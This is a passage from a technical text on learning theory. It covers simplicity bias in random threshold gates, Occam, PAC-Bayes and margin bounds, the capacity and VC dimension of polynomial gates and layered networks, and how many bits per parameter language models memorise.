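| Inputs with label 1, t | Example | Functions | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 1 | x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND NOT x₃ | 3 | 1/24 |
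| 2 | x₁ AND NOT x₂ | 6 | 1/48 |
| 3 | x₁ AND NOT (x₂ AND x₃) | 6 | 1/48 on average |
| 4 | x₁ | 6 | 1/48 on average |
| 5 | x₁ OR (x₃ AND NOT x₂) | 6 | 1/48 |
| 6 | x₁ OR x₂ | 3 | 1/24 |
| 7 | x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃ | 1 | 1/8 |

Equal counting would give each function 1/32. The constant 0 is four times as likely as that.

### Sampling gates with seven inputs

The difference grows quickly with n. The region counts in Chroman and Singhal (2021), *Computations associated with the resonance arrangement*, give 347,326,352 functions for the gate with seven inputs and no threshold. The constant 0 still has probability 1/128, about 2.7 million times what it would be if all the functions were equally likely.

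Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random settings of this gate and recorded how often each function appeared. They wrote each function as a string of 128 output bits and measured its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when the string repeats patterns. Some functions appeared many orders of magnitude more often than others, and the highest probability at each complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose.

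The sample shows only the more probable functions, because there are more functions than draws and Mingard and colleagues discarded any function that appeared only once. The remaining functions each have a probability of at least about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is roughly seven times the probability each would have if all functions were equally likely.

The uniform distribution of t explains part of this simplicity bias. A function with few 1s has a short formula, because we can list the inputs that get label 1. But functions with the same t also differ in probability. If the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, the gate computes x₁ when w₁ is positive, all the other weights are negative, and w₁ is greater than the sum of their absolute values. The probability of this is 2^(−n)/n!. With five inputs, x₁ is about three times as likely as the average function with 16 ones.

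Adding a random threshold usually strengthens the bias. A very small threshold affects the output only on the all-zero input, and it splits the probability of the constant 0 equally between the two constants. As the spread of the threshold grows, the threshold dominates the weights, and the probability of each constant approaches 1/2.

Mingard and colleagues also ranked the functions of the gate with a threshold by probability. The probabilities fell roughly as a power of the rank. Extending the fitted line until the probabilities added up to 1 gave an estimate of 7.63 billion functions. The true number, T₇, is 8.38 billion. The agreement is partly luck, since changing the fitted slope by 0.005 would change the estimate by more than a third.

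### The Occam bound

The finite-class bound allows the same probability of failure for each function. We can instead divide the allowance unequally. Before seeing any examples, assign each function f a probability P(f), and let

ε(f) = (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/m.

By the same argument as for the finite-class bound, a function f with error above ε(f) fits m random examples with probability less than δ · P(f), and these probabilities add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function f that fits the examples has error at most ε(f). This is often called an Occam bound, because it is tighter for functions we considered likely in advance. When P(f) = 1/T_n for every f, it is the same as the finite-class bound.

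A learner that outputs the most probable function consistent with its examples therefore reaches error ε after

m = (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples, where f is now the target. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe an equivalent way to see this. If a random draw of the weights gives the target with probability p, a learner that keeps drawing until it fits the data needs at most about 1/p draws on average. It behaves as if it were choosing from a class of only 1/p functions.

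This example compares a likely and an unlikely target function for a gate with n = 100 inputs, no threshold, and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The likely target outputs 1 only when x₁ is on and every other input is off. Exactly n functions output 1 on a single input vector (t = 1), and they share a total probability of 2^(−n) equally, so this one has probability 2^(−n)/n.

The unlikely target finds the highest-numbered input that is on and outputs 1 if that number is even. It is easy to describe, but its weights must alternate in sign, and each must outweigh all the earlier weights of the opposite sign together. Write the size of each weight as the total it must outweigh plus a surplus. The largest weight is then a sum of surpluses multiplied by Fibonacci numbers. It can be at most 1, and the volume of the allowed region gives the target a probability of

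2^(−n)/(n! · F₁F₂ ⋯ F_(n−1)),

where F₁, F₂, F₃, F₄, … are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, ….

| Target | log₂(1/P), in bits | Examples for ε = δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 100 | 1,450 |
| 1 on a single input vector | 107 | 1,540 |
| x₁ | 625 | 8,700 |
| parity of the highest input that is on | 3,947 | 54,800 |
| a function with no more than an equal share | at least 9,284 | at least 128,800 |

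The last row follows because a 100-input gate without a threshold can compute at least T₉₉ functions. If one input is always on, its weight acts as a threshold for the other 99.

The likely target needs only about 1% of the examples in the last row. But the support vector machine's guarantee is 5,923 examples for every target, which is better than the Occam bound for x₁. Every value of t has probability 2^(−n), so no function can be more likely than that. This version of the Occam bound therefore always requires at least about 0.69n/ε examples. For simple functions this bound is better than the n² count, but it never grows more slowly than the VC dimension.

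Other choices of P can give a better bound. If we expect the target to copy one of the 100 inputs, we can give each of these 100 functions probability 1/200, and then 166 examples are enough when the target is x₁. The bound holds for any P chosen before seeing the data, but it is useful only if P gives the target a large enough probability.

### Typical functions and PAC-Bayes

Simplicity bias makes a few functions very likely, but a typical random gate does not compute one of them. The earlier estimate was that a random consistent student makes about 0.43n² mistakes. At two bits per mistake, this implies that identifying a random gate's function takes at least about 0.87n² bits on average. For a typical random gate, the Occam bound is only slightly tighter than the bound that counts all functions equally.

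PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the functions that fit the data. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights fit the whole training set S. According to the version in Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the error of a learner that picks a random consistent setting is at most about

ln(1/P(S))/m,

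apart from smaller terms. P(S) is at least the probability of the target and usually far larger, because many functions agree with the target on the training set.

If the target also comes from random weights, the average of log₂(1/P(S)) is the information in the training labels, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of dichotomies. With 100 inputs and 5,923 examples, this is at most 728 bits, even though specifying the target may take thousands. The bound then grows like n, up to a logarithmic factor, for typical targets as well as simple ones.

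### Margins and the perceptron rule

Both the Occam bound and the VC dimension ignore how far the inputs are from the separating hyperplane. Let R be the length of the longest input vector and γ the margin. For a source whose inputs all stay at least γ from the target's hyperplane, the perceptron convergence theorem limits the number of mistakes to

M ≤ (R/γ)².

This is the earlier bound (n + 1)U²/ξ² in different notation. There, n + 1 was the largest squared length of an input vector, including an entry for the threshold, and ξ/U was the margin. The new form does not contain n, so adding inputs to the gate changes the bound only if it changes R or γ.

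Suppose a gate must compute the majority of n = 1,000,000 inputs, each 1 or −1, and at least three quarters of the entries agree in every input vector it receives. With all weights equal to 1, the weighted sum is at least n/2 away from 0. Dividing by the length of the weight vector, √n, gives a margin γ of √n/2. Each input vector has length R = √n, so the perceptron rule makes at most (R/γ)² = 4 mistakes, although the VC dimension is about a million.

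This also limits the error on new examples. If the rule runs through m random examples and we randomly pick one of the m gates it held just before each example, the picked gate's average error is at most (R/γ)²/m. This is because a gate's generalisation error is the chance that it mislabels the next example. For the majority gate, 80 examples are enough for an average error of at most 5%.

The whole Boolean cube has no such gap around the hyperplane. Suppose the inputs are 1 or −1, the threshold is 0, and the function depends on all n inputs. Then for each i, flipping xᵢ changes the output on some input vector. The flip changes the weighted sum by 2|wᵢ|, so one of the two sums is within |wᵢ| of 0. If the weight vector has length 1, the smallest |wᵢ| is at most 1/√n, so the margin is too. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) notes that only weights of equal size on an odd number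 of inputs reach this maximum.

The value of (R/γ)² is therefore at least n² for any such function, which is worse than the VC dimension. Functions that need very large weights have much smaller margins, so the perceptron rule can make exponentially many mistakes on them. A margin bound helps when the source avoids inputs near the hyperplane.

### Bounds for large margins

The mistake bound requires a margin on every input the source can produce. Generalisation bounds need only the margin on the training set, which the learner can measure. Write k for (R/γ)². Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, trace these bounds to Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor, who proved in 1999 that every gate with training margin γ has an error of order at most

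(k ln² m + ln(1/δ))/m.

Grønlund and colleagues replaced ln² m with ln m in 2020. Larsen and Schalburg reduced it to ln(em/k), which matches a lower bound up to a constant factor. Their theorem also covers training sets in which some examples fall short of the margin.

Larsen and Schalburg's proof builds on an argument that reduces margins to counting. A random projection maps the weights and inputs into a space whose dimension depends on k and m but not on n. Rounding the projected weights to a grid leaves finitely many settings. With a large margin, projection and rounding rarely move an example across the hyperplane, so counting the settings on the grid is enough. Larsen and Schalburg removed the excess logarithm by showing that the rounding errors on the training set and on new inputs largely cancel.

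The remaining logarithm is necessary for a bound that covers every gate with the given margin, but not for the support vector machine, which picks the gate with the largest one. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most

648 · (k + ln(1/δ))/m

whenever a gate with threshold 0 separates the examples. R and γ are again measured on the training set. The proof resembles the one that removed the logarithm from the VC bound, but here the number of support vectors plays no part.

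- Draw m + ℓ examples and set ℓ of them aside. Leaving aside new inputs longer than R, which a separate argument covers, a machine with error ε mislabels all ℓ with probability ε^ℓ.
- Any ℓ of the examples could have been the ones set aside. So ε^ℓ, averaged over training sets, equals the average share of groups of ℓ that the machine mislabels completely after training on the rest.
- Hanneke and Kontorovich prove that at most e^(8k + 2ℓ) groups have this property. If an example is in one such group but not in another, the two resulting machines give it clearly different weighted sums. The limit k on the squared length of the weights leaves room for only so many different machines.
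- There are at least (m/ℓ)^ℓ groups in total. Choosing ℓ close to 8k + ln(1/δ) gives an error of order ℓ/m.

For the majority gate with a million inputs, k is at most 4, and about 90,700 examples are enough to guarantee an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. The dimension-based guarantee for the support vector machine would require about 57 million examples. The constant 648 is probably far from the best possible, but the bound does not depend on the number of inputs.

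### The choice of random weights

One objection to simplicity bias is that it depends on the distribution of the weights. Sign symmetry fixes the distribution of t but not the probabilities of functions with the same t. With three inputs and uniform weights, all six functions with t = 4 are equally likely. With normal weights, x₁ has probability 2.7%, while each of the three functions that don't copy an input has probability 1.5%. Mingard and colleagues found a similar effect with five inputs. Under normal weights, x₁ was about ten times as likely as the average function with the same t, but under uniform weights it was three times as likely.

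Without sign symmetry, the result for t fails completely. If all the weights are positive, the gate always computes OR.

The coding of the inputs also matters. If they are 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, opposite input vectors have opposite weighted sums, so a gate without a threshold always gives label 1 to exactly half of the input vectors. Mingard and colleagues regard this as an exception caused by symmetry. They still found a bias towards simple functions among functions that give label 1 to half the inputs, and adding a random threshold restored the bias towards functions with very few or very many 1s.

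### Whether training follows the same probabilities

Training also need not pick a random setting from those consistent with the examples. Pakman and colleagues note that, for a single gate and separable examples, gradient descent converges to the gate with the largest margin. This makes little difference for random targets, where the support vector machine's typical error is only about a fifth lower than the random student's, but it could matter more for particular targets.

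Most of the direct evidence comes from networks. Mingard and colleagues trained a small network on 32 of the 128 input vectors of a seven-input Boolean function. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time, found most functions about as often as random sampling did.

That agreement does not show that the bias causes good generalisation. To test whether it does, Mingard, Rees and colleagues increased the spread of the initial weights in a ten-layer network, which weakened its bias towards simple functions. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, this network made many more errors than the original on simple targets, and both did poorly on very complex ones. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), concludes that good generalisation requires both a bias towards simple functions and structured data.

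Pakman and colleagues found a much larger difference between training and random sampling. They studied image classifiers in which each weight is 1 or −1, and used a method from statistical physics to estimate the typical accuracy of random weight settings that fit every training example. These are the results for their basic network on handwritten digits.

| Training images | Random consistent setting | Gradient descent | Difference in points |
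|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The difference shrank with more data in most but not all comparisons. With few examples, the probabilities under random weights were therefore a poor guide to what training finds.

Two other papers suggest further limits. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports that gradient descent with a low learning rate can fit the data while retaining much of the network's initial bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes networks with special activation functions that favour complex functions instead. It also cites evidence that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can favour simple functions so strongly that they fail to learn some Boolean functions from noisy data.

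These findings limit what we can infer about training from random weights, but they do not affect the Occam bound, which holds for any learner. The bound gives only a weak guarantee, however, if training finds a function that random weights rarely produce.

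## Capacity of polynomial gates and networks

No linear threshold gate can compute XOR, but a gate that also weighs the product of its two inputs can, and so can a small network of linear gates. Both extensions increase the cardinal capacity and the VC dimension, though not always by the same factor.

### Polynomial threshold gates

A polynomial threshold gate of degree d gives weights to products of up to d different inputs as well as to single inputs. (Powers add nothing, because x₁² = x₁ when x₁ is 0 or 1.) For example, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a degree-2 gate with threshold 1 computes XOR. Counting the threshold, the gate has

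D = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

adjustable numbers.

If we treat each product as an extra input, the polynomial gate becomes a linear gate with D − 1 inputs that receives only 2^n different vectors. Its VC dimension is therefore at most D, and it is exactly D because the gate shatters the D input vectors with at most d ones. To show this, we can set the labels of these vectors one at a time, in increasing order of the number of ones. The product of the inputs that equal 1 in a given vector is 0 on every earlier vector, so its weight can set the new label without changing the earlier labels.

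For three inputs, the two measures are as follows.

| Degree | VC dimension | Functions | Cardinal capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 6.70 |
| 2 | 7 | 254 | 7.99 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 8.00 |

The two functions missing at degree 2 are parity and its complement. Adding a degree-2 polynomial's values on the four vectors with an even number of ones and subtracting its values on the other four always gives 0. Parity or its complement would give all eight terms the same sign, so they could not cancel. Any other function gives terms of both signs, and we can choose their sizes so that the sum is 0.

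For larger n, the region count limits the number of functions to r(2^n, D), which gives about nD bits when d is small. Baldi and Vershynin proved that this limit is accurate for every fixed degree, so the cardinal capacity is

n^(d+1)/d!

bits, with a relative error that tends to zero. The best earlier lower bound, from Michael Saks in 1993, was too small by a factor of about d + 1. Zuev's lemma about regions and intersections carries over directly to polynomial gates. The difficulty is that the entries of the longer input vectors are not independent, since x₁ and x₂ determine x₁x₂. Baldi and Vershynin dealt with this by using a theorem about error-correcting codes.

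With 100 inputs, a degree-2 gate has a VC dimension of 5,051 and a cardinal capacity of at most about 450,000 bits. This upper bound is about 89 times the VC dimension, close to the linear gate's ratio of 94.

In October 2026, Anthony extended the result to every degree from 1 to n. The extended result gives the logarithm of the region count to within a relative error of order (log n)²/n. But the capacity is not always about n bits per adjustable number. When d is a small fixed fraction of n, D grows exponentially and the capacity is only about n − log₂ D bits per adjustable number. Near d = n/2, D is about half of 2^n and the capacity is close to 2^n bits, the maximum for any class. This is about two bits per adjustable number, the same as a linear gate's storage capacity.

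This agreement suggests that a degree of about n/2 is just enough to compute a random Boolean function. *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* (Anthony, 2026) proves this. For all but a tiny fraction of functions, the lowest degree that works is n/2 when n is even and one of the two whole numbers nearest n/2 when n is odd. The proof starts from the formula that counts odd sets of inputs, then shows that odd sets are rare at this degree by relating them to recovering a codeword after a random half of its entries is erased.

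### A formula for layered networks

In a layered network, every gate takes the outputs of all the gates in the layer before it. Let n₁ be the number of inputs and n₂, …, n_L the numbers of linear threshold gates in the later layers. Baldi and Vershynin proved that the cardinal capacity of the network is, up to a constant factor,

Σ min(n₁, …, n_k) · n_k · n_(k+1), summed over k from 1 to L − 1.

The sum is an upper bound if every layer before the last has at least four units. The lower bound requires that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the later ones, and its constant is unspecified.

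A gate in layer k + 1 has n_k inputs, so on its own it could have a capacity of about n_k² bits. But if some earlier layer has only b units, at most 2^b different vectors can reach the gate. Its capacity on those vectors is at most b · n_k bits, which explains the minimum in the formula.

The following two networks both have 1,000 inputs, one output and 2,001,000 weights. The first has two hidden layers of 1,000 gates each. The second has hidden layers of 250, 1,400 and 1,000 gates, so its first hidden layer is a bottleneck.

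| Layer of gates | Wide network (million bits) | Bottlenecked network (million bits) | Bottlenecked network if gate capacities added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 1,000 | 250 | 250 |
| Second hidden | 1,000 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Third hidden | none | 350 | 1,960 |
| Output | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Total | 2,001 | 688 | 2,299 |

Adding the gates' capacities gives a higher total for the bottlenecked network than for the wide one, but the bottlenecked network's actual limit is about a third of the wide network's.

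Even without a bottleneck, a network's capacity can be less than the sum of its gates' capacities, because different settings of the gates may give the same network function. Swapping two hidden gates along with their outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, and a hidden gate has no effect if the output gate doesn't depend on it. For the lower bound, Baldi and Vershynin had to show that the resulting loss of capacity is small.

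Multiplexing gives a lower bound on the capacity of a network with one hidden layer. Consider a network with 100 inputs, 16 hidden gates and one output gate. Four of the inputs serve as an address that selects one hidden gate. Each hidden gate is a single linear threshold gate, which can compute any threshold function of the other 96 inputs when its address is selected and output 0 otherwise. The output gate computes OR. By changing the address, we can read all 16 functions from the one output, so the network can compute at least T₉₆¹⁶ functions, which gives a capacity of at least about 139,500 bits. Adding up the capacities of all 17 gates gives an upper bound of about 151,800 bits.

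### The VC dimension of a network

Counting thresholds as weights, the VC dimension of a threshold network with W weights is at most of order W log W. The proof takes m fixed inputs and goes through the gates in order. Once the earlier gates are fixed, a gate with w weights can label the m inputs in at most (em/w)^w ways. The product of these bounds over all gates limits the number of dichotomies, and the network can shatter the m inputs only if this product is at least 2^m. For a network with G gates, this gives m ≤ 2W log₂(eG).

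*Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* (Maass, 1994) constructs networks whose VC dimension exceeds W, even with binary inputs. Many researchers had expected the logarithm to be unnecessary. The VC dimension of a single gate equals its number of adjustable parameters, so the VC dimensions of all the gates add up to W, and it was hard to imagine how a network could exceed this sum.

Maass's network works like a lookup table. Each input specifies a row p and a column q, each from 1 to n, and a bit position from 1 to log₂ n. The network must be able to return whatever label we choose for each of these n² log₂ n inputs.

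- The labels for one row and column form a string of log₂ n bits, which we can read as a number i.
- Suppose first that no number occurs twice in a column. For each column and each number i, one weight stores the row in which i occurs.
- Two gates for each i compare that weight with p. One checks that p is at least as large and the other that it is no larger, so both output 1 only for the correct i.
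- The next layer reads the requested bit of i from these gates.
- Numbers may repeat in a real table, so Maass writes each table as a combination of four tables without repeats.

Each of these weights is a whole number from 1 to n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write, and a constant fraction of those bits encodes the labels we chose. The network has about 16n² weights, so its VC dimension exceeds the sum over the gates only when log₂ n is more than 16. The smallest network in the construction that meets this condition has n = 131,072 and about a million gates. The result settles the order of growth but has little effect for networks of ordinary size.

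The upper bounds on the VC dimension are nearly equal for the wide and bottlenecked networks above, at about 50 and 51 million. The VC bound depends only on the numbers of weights and gates, whereas the limit on cardinal capacity depends on how the layers are arranged.

Shattering requires only one favourable set of inputs, but Vershynin (2020), in *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and ReLU Activations*, studied how many arbitrary labels a network can fit on any set of inputs that are not too close together. Up to logarithmic factors, a network can fit at least about as many labels as it has connections from the second hidden layer onward. A moderate bottleneck does not reduce this number, because later layers can spread the inputs apart again.

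Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the weighted sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension of ReLU networks also grows with depth. For a network with W weights and L layers, it is of order WL log W, unless L is almost as large as W.

### Structural regularisation and random labels

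Dividing a fixed number of units among more layers reduces the cardinal capacity. With N units in L equal layers, the capacity is of order N³/L². Baldi and Vershynin call this structural regularisation and propose it as a partial explanation of why deep networks often predict well despite having more weights than training examples. They add that the functions deep networks compute tend to be more regular. The first hidden layer divides the input space into regions where the output is constant, so a smaller first layer gives fewer places where the output can change.

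The reduction depends on holding the number of units fixed. If we fix the number of weights instead, every network whose hidden layers are at least as wide as its input has a capacity of about n₁W bits, whatever its depth.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this more directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, then replaced the labels with random ones and trained the same networks again. The table gives results without weight decay or altered copies of the images.

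| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to discourage overfitting, did not generally prevent this, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels.

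A function class that can fit most ways of assigning ten labels to 50,000 images contains at least roughly 10^50,000 functions. The finite-class bound on the error is then at least about ln 10 ≈ 2.3, which is useless because no error exceeds 1. VC bounds fail for a similar reason, since with two labels, a class that produces at least half of all labellings of m inputs must have a VC dimension of about m/2 or more, by the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

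Low capacity therefore cannot explain the good results on real labels, because the network has the same capacity in both experiments and can memorise the entire training set. Inception and the network with three hidden layers have similar numbers of parameters and both fitted the random labels perfectly, but their test accuracies on real labels differ by 33 points. The difference must come from which of the many fitting functions training produces. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes that these networks do not have a simple model class, even counting only the functions that training can reach.

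The experiments do not rule out a smaller role for structural regularisation. The networks had enough capacity to fit every label, so the experiments cannot show what happens when the data exceed that capacity.

### Bits per parameter in language models

Language models are often in that position. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits of training data a model can hold. They trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A sequence therefore carries 64 · 11 = 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another.

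If a trained model gives a sequence probability p, a compression program can use the model to encode the sequence in about −log₂ p bits. The saving relative to 704 bits is the amount the model has memorised. As Morris and colleagues added sequences, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Other measurements use different data and training methods. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measures factual knowledge, while *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) uses random facts that link a subject and a relation to an object. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) studies LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model.

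| Source | Memorised data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.78 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | facts | 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, six largest data sets | 2.04–2.19 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | random tokens | 2.0–3.4 |
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | 3.5–3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | random tokens | 3.95 |

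*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the usual range and estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from how many facts they store. But the figure varies with the type of layer and the length of training. In adapters with about 37,000 parameters, Tan and colleagues found 2.03 bits per parameter in attention layers and 3.06 in feedforward layers. Stopping training after 16,000 steps instead of 256,000 lowered the measured values by 14 to 34%.

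The number of bits per parameter also depends on which parameters we count. In Basareh and colleagues' largest test, a model memorised 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. Nearly all its parameters were in the table that stores a vector for each subject, object and relation. Counting all the parameters gives about 2.2 bits per parameter, but counting only the 4,617 outside the table gives about 152.

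These measurements show how much arbitrary data a model can reproduce, which is closer to a gate's storage capacity than to its cardinal capacity, which depends on how many functions it can compute. They also depend on training, which may not find the best weights, so Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound.

A model's cardinal capacity is at most the number of bits used to store each parameter, multiplied by the number of parameters. Increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits therefore doubles this limit, but Morris and colleagues found that it raised the memorised amount only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. In threshold networks with unlimited precision, the cardinal capacity can reach about n₁ bits per weight and so grows with the number of inputs, whereas the measured figures for language models stay within a few bits per parameter.

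Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. Performance on new text worsened as the training data approached the model's capacity and improved once the data exceeded it. They suggest that a model without room for each example has to store what the examples share. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, and they cite such a model trained on about 7 terabytes of text. Limited capacity may therefore help such a model generalise, but the relevant capacity is how much data it can memorise, not how many functions it can compute.
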